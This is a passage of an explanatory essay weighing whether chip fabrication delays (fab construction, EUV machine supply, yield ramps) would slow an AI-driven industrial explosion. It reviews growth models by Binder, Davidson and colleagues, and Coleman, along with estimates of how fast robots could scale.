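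Later doublings come faster. With a half-year lag and half of output invested, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. Delays therefore slow growth most at the beginning, which supports the critic's claim that chip production would start slowly. They also make early growth a poor predictor of later growth.

### What the model assumes about chip fabs

A more detailed version of the model gives each sector its own lags and produces growth of 0.68 a year, close to the result with two lags. For advanced semiconductors, it starts from a production cycle of 90 days, the time a wafer spends in the fab. In the model, automation shortens production cycles threefold in most industries, which would bring the wafer's time in the fab to about 30 days. The model also gives semiconductor fabs a separate lag for getting the finished plant to work properly, and shortens it about threefold.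 If TSMC's ramp of one to two years shrank by that much, it would take four to eight months.

The 0.68 figure therefore depends on much of the acceleration that the critic doubts. The calculation leaves out all time spent on permits and other regulation, and it cuts physical work to the fastest times builders have demonstrated, with robot crews working day and night. It keeps some minimum times, including those for concrete to set and for a fab to raise its yield.

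The lags also leave out order backlogs. If a machine takes three months to make but customers wait three years to get one, the lag in the model is three months. Omitting backlogs is reasonable for an economy in steady growth, where toolmakers expand along with their customers, but much less so for the first few years of a chip build-out, when manufacturers would be competing for EUV machines that ASML already cannot make fast enough.

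Growth in total output also doesn't guarantee growth in leading-edge chips. The tables put advanced and older semiconductors in the same sector, and the simplified version used for the transition merges them into electronics as a whole. A shortage of EUV machines could therefore hold back AI chips while the sector as a whole kept growing. In a forum reply to a reader, Binder (posting as djbinder) doubted that semiconductors would be the bottleneck but conceded that the model might have missed a bottleneck within a larger sector.

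## Whether AI could shorten the delay

Binder's growth figures assume that automated fabs would finish wafers and reach full output about three times as fast as today's. Davidson and colleagues' main reply to the objection rests on a similar assumption, that progress in the fast loops will cut the time it takes to build fabs. Better AI workers could finish each task sooner, and a larger number of them could work on more tasks at once. Davidson and colleagues also expect anyone trying to speed up AI to work directly on shortening the delay, for example by inventing quicker ways to build fabs.

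### How far software gets first

"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" describes three scenarios as fairly plausible. They differ mainly in how much progress comes from software before further progress has to come from chips.

In the gradual scenario, the software and chip technology feedback loops are too weak to make progress accelerate, even together, until AI also automates chip production. Growth then starts slowly because of the delays. In the bumpy scenario, software progress accelerates but slows after adding about three orders of magnitude of effective compute, and the chip loops later start somewhat slowly. In the rapid scenario, software adds six orders of magnitude or more. The resulting technology shortens the other delays so much that the chip loops start very quickly, before software progress has noticeably slowed.

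All three scenarios end in very fast growth, but AI removes much of the delay before the chip loops begin only in the rapid one. Davidson and colleagues equate three orders of magnitude with one jump in capability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so software provides about one such jump in the bumpy scenario and at least two in the rapid one. The paper doesn't explain why two jumps would be enough to speed up construction when one would not be, so the boundary is a matter of judgement.

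The reply is weakest in the gradual scenario. Software gains stop early there, so there is no burst of superhuman engineering to redesign fabs before the slow loop begins. Shorter construction times have to come from the slow loop itself. AI and robots together can do all the work in the chip supply chain, but the first few fabs still take about as long to build as they do now.

Even a long run of software progress might help less than the reply implies. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, accept that some technologies might not advance faster until physical industry starts to expand, because researchers need physical equipment to run experiments. Chip manufacturing is a likely example, since engineers improve it by running wafers through fab equipment.

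### The Samsung engineer's argument

John Coleman, the Samsung engineer, makes the most detailed case that the delay would last. His post is in *John Coleman's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. He wrote it with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in late September 2025, so the post dates from then at the earliest.

Even with very fast AI and capable robots, Coleman expects growth in advanced chip capacity to rise only from 14% a year to about 17–18%. Capacity would then double every 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of every 5.3. After three years, the world would have only 8–11% more advanced capacity than it would have had otherwise.

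Engineering and planning account for little of the delay. Coleman thinks AI might do the engineering 100 to 1,000 times faster and save three to six months of construction through better scheduling, but the physical steps would remain. Workers need four to five months to assemble an EUV machine, or seven to nine including its installation in the fab. Before that, suppliers have to grind the optics and make other specialised parts. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and some equipment has to run for weeks or months before slow failures show up.

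Improving yield, Coleman's own field, is especially hard to speed up. A change in the 50th step can cause a defect in the 350th, and engineers cannot predict all these interactions. Sensors miss some causes, and some failures appear only when the fab is running a thousand wafers a day. A simulation can't include a type of defect that nobody has discovered yet. Leading fabs have therefore needed one to two years of trial runs. AI could analyse each batch almost immediately, but it would still have to wait for the fab to process the next one.

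Robots add little in this account because leading fabs are already automated except for maintenance and repair. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1%.

Coleman also lists what would change this view:

- simulations that predict yield without test wafers
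- ASML going from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years
- concrete that reaches full strength in hours
- a way of printing chips that avoids EUV and that manufacturers could expand quickly
- past cases in which automation removed the need for physical trial and error in a complex industry

### How much of the wait is physical

Coleman is 70–80% confident in the analysis of the bottlenecks but much less confident in the growth forecast. The forecast also has a short horizon. Fabs take years to build, so most of those that will open in the next two to three years are already under construction, and the forecast mainly estimates how much output AI could get from existing and half-built fabs. It hardly covers fabs that AI and robots would plan, equip and build from the start.

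The assumed AI is also fast but no better than human experts, whereas the rapid scenario depends on AI that finds methods people have missed. Coleman treats robots mostly as technicians inside fabs, but in the chip production loop they would also build the fabs, the EUV machines and the suppliers' factories.

Capacity growth might match the forecast of 17–18% even without advanced AI. Suppose advanced capacity grows by 14% in 2026, and the amount added each year is proportional to deliveries of EUV machines. If deliveries rise by 30% in 2027 and again in 2028, as ASML hopes, capacity growth rises to about 16% and then 18%. Growth would be slower if newer chips need more EUV steps per wafer, but the calculation suggests that 17–18% is a low estimate for a world with cheap expert labour and capable robots.

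Coleman's constraints also differ in how much money, labour or intelligence could do about them.

| Constraint | Time today | Kind of limit | What could relieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | About a month | Physical minimum with current materials | New materials or building methods |
| Construction | 18–38 months | Mostly labour and coordination | Robot crews working day and night |
| Waiting for an EUV machine | 12–18 months or more | Queue | More output from ASML |
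| Optics and other EUV parts | Varies | Shortage of suppliers | Money, robots and new supplier factories |
| Assembling and installing an EUV machine | 7–9 months | Mostly labour, plus some testing | More shifts; extra assembly lines raise output but don't speed up each machine |
| One wafer run | Up to several months | Part physical minimum, part queue for machines | Spare machines, so that wafers wait less |
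| Raising yield | 1–2 years | Several wafer runs, one after another | Learning more from each run |
| Burn-in tests | Weeks to months | Physical minimum | Little, unless AI can predict slow failures |

Construction time could be shortened the most. Coleman's estimate is 18 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Physical limits, such as how fast concrete sets, are the same in both places, so they cannot explain the 20-month difference. The yield ramp could also be shortened somewhat. If a run takes three months, there is time for only four to eight runs in sequence, and engineers might need fewer if they tested more settings on each batch. Shortening a single run is much harder.

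These figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly a fab could be built and brought into production. Denain and Rivière (2026), in the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, find that companies in China can build a robot factory in as little as six to nine months. If a fab could be built as quickly, installing machines ordered in advance might add three or four months, and three wafer runs another three to nine, for a total of 12 to 22 months, compared with three to five years now. This estimate is optimistic, because a fab's clean room makes it harder to build than a robot factory, but achieving it would require no new physics.

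A cut of that size would help only moderately at first. In the example economy used earlier, the doubling time would fall from about 24 months to 14 to 17 months. If capital later became ten times as productive, the same cut would matter more, reducing the doubling time from about 9 months to 3.5 to 5 months.

### Robots that build more robots

Davidson and Hadshar describe an industrial explosion, the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They use two methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots could double at the start, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it.

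One method is to estimate how fast factories could copy themselves. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If they made only factories and machines, they could double their capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that superhuman management could cut this time by a factor of two to four. After allowing for other costs, they estimate a year or less.

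The other method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for its own construction. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average worker could do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar point out that this figure is too low because making robots on this scale would require new factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which is spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every 12 months, the factory would have to pay for itself about ten times as fast. Factories also normally take one to two years to build. Five-month doublings would require companies to build them in weeks, which would be extremely expensive and probably impossible without better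 technology. These costs stop mattering much at a doubling time of about two years. Replacing human office workers with cheap AI might then halve that time, which again gives about a year.

The note's main text puts the initial doubling time at around a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". A fab also takes a few years to build, so a critic could accept the longer figure without weakening the objection. Both methods also describe manufacturing in general or humanoid robots, and neither includes the long wait for a working fab.

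Denain and Rivière provide firmer evidence about robots. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing suppliers make enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They stress that reducers are far easier to make than chips, because reducers need accuracy in micrometres instead of nanometres and don't require clean rooms. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could plausibly reach 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

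Building a Tesla Gigafactory takes about 2,000 workers, so even 500,000 capable robots would be enough for 250 such crews. A shortage of robots would probably not limit fab construction for long. But much of the first year after the surge would go into building robot factories, so robots would not reach fab sites in large numbers until later. The forecast leaves out superintelligent management and robots that build robots, so it is a better guide to the early years than to later ones.

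### From years to days

Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves, which show how costs fall as an industry produces more, to estimate later growth. They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, and 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 10¹⁴. As the number of robots grows from 100,000 to 10¹⁴, the doubling time falls to a few days in their conservative calculation, a few hours in the median one and less than a second in the aggressive one.

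The calculation implies that a factory could copy itself in under a second, which is impossible. It gives this result because experience curves measure cost, and making a fab cheaper doesn't make its wafers come out any sooner. Davidson and Hadshar themselves caution that they extrapolate only from robots, and that another kind of capital could hold back everything else if it improved more slowly and had no substitute. Fabs and EUV machines are obvious candidates.

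Both Forethought papers therefore use biology to estimate a speed limit. In warm conditions, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become about 200 in eight days, a doubling time of roughly one day. Every fly has a brain, so the population's total computing power doubles at the same rate. Davidson and colleagues argue that machines designed to copy themselves might do so even faster, because evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible design.

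They also accept that the comparison with flies is imperfect. A fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and hardware that can may take longer to make. Flies also eat food that other organisms have produced, while a chip industry has to purify its own silicon and build its own tools. *The Industrial Explosion* offers rats, whose population can double in about six weeks, as a more cautious comparison.

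The flies show that physics allows something with a brain to copy itself in days, but they don't show how engineers could get from lithography to machines that do the same. Davidson and Hadshar expect the fastest growth to come from nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at the atomic scale. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, also discusses the case for weekly doubling times. The fruit-fly argument has the same weakness that Grilo (2026) sees in Binder's analyses. Introducing another Forethought podcast in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo comments that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

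### Whether chips would hold back everything else

Readers of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the concern that a single slow industry could limit growth. One had expected cutting-edge chip production to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and thought doubling it every year with current technology might be tricky. djbinder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip sector can make up for longer waits.

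At moderate growth rates, the chip sector can make up for construction delays by investing more in advance. Suppose the effective lag for a fab is 2.5 years and the economy doubles every 14 months. The economy then doubles about twice during the wait, so the chip sector has to commit about 4.4 times as much investment as it would with no delay. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely affect growth, so the economy could afford this. If the economy doubled every six months, it would double five times during the wait, and the chip sector would need 32 times as much investment.

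The reader answered that everything depends on whether huge spending can expand such a complex industry at all, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first. A commenter on the paper by Davidson and colleagues suggested, as a partial solution, that a full-stack explosion might look like AI enlarging the whole economy, with chip production as the most important part, and the authors agreed. This general growth would give ASML more suppliers and more electricity, but it wouldn't shorten a wafer run.

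History gives some support to both sides. Denain and Rivière report that US fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. But synthetic rubber, which the United States had to build up from almost nothing, took four years despite enormous government funding. A leading-edge fab is probably closer to the rubber case, because few existing plants could switch to making advanced chips the way car factories could switch to military production.

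Paying more could raise the supply of EUV machines above current output. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that data centre owners could pay double for power equipment to get it sooner, because power generation is only about 7% of a data centre's cost. At Coleman's price of about $300 million each, paying double for 65 EUV machines a year would add about $20 billion to their annual cost, just under a third of TSMC's 2026 capital budget. Chipmakers could probably pay that, but it is much less certain that the companies that make the optics could use the money to increase production within a year or two.

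Forecasts of EUV supply have already changed quickly. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, named ASML as the main constraint on AI computing power by 2030. *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), a summary of the interview, gives a forecast of about 70 EUV machines a year, growing to about 100 by 2030. If ASML makes the 105–110 machines it hopes for in 2028, it will pass the 2030 figure two years early, before AI has automated any large part of its supply chain. That increase would still be well short of the tripling that would change Coleman's mind.

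Another reader of Binder's post suggested that even if EUV lithography is hard to expand, factories could make many more chips with larger features. These would work well in robots and industrial equipment that don't need the newest chips, leaving more leading-edge capacity for AI. Running AI itself on older chips costs more because they perform fewer operations per joule. The same computing power would need more chips and more electricity, and the electricity supply is slow to expand.
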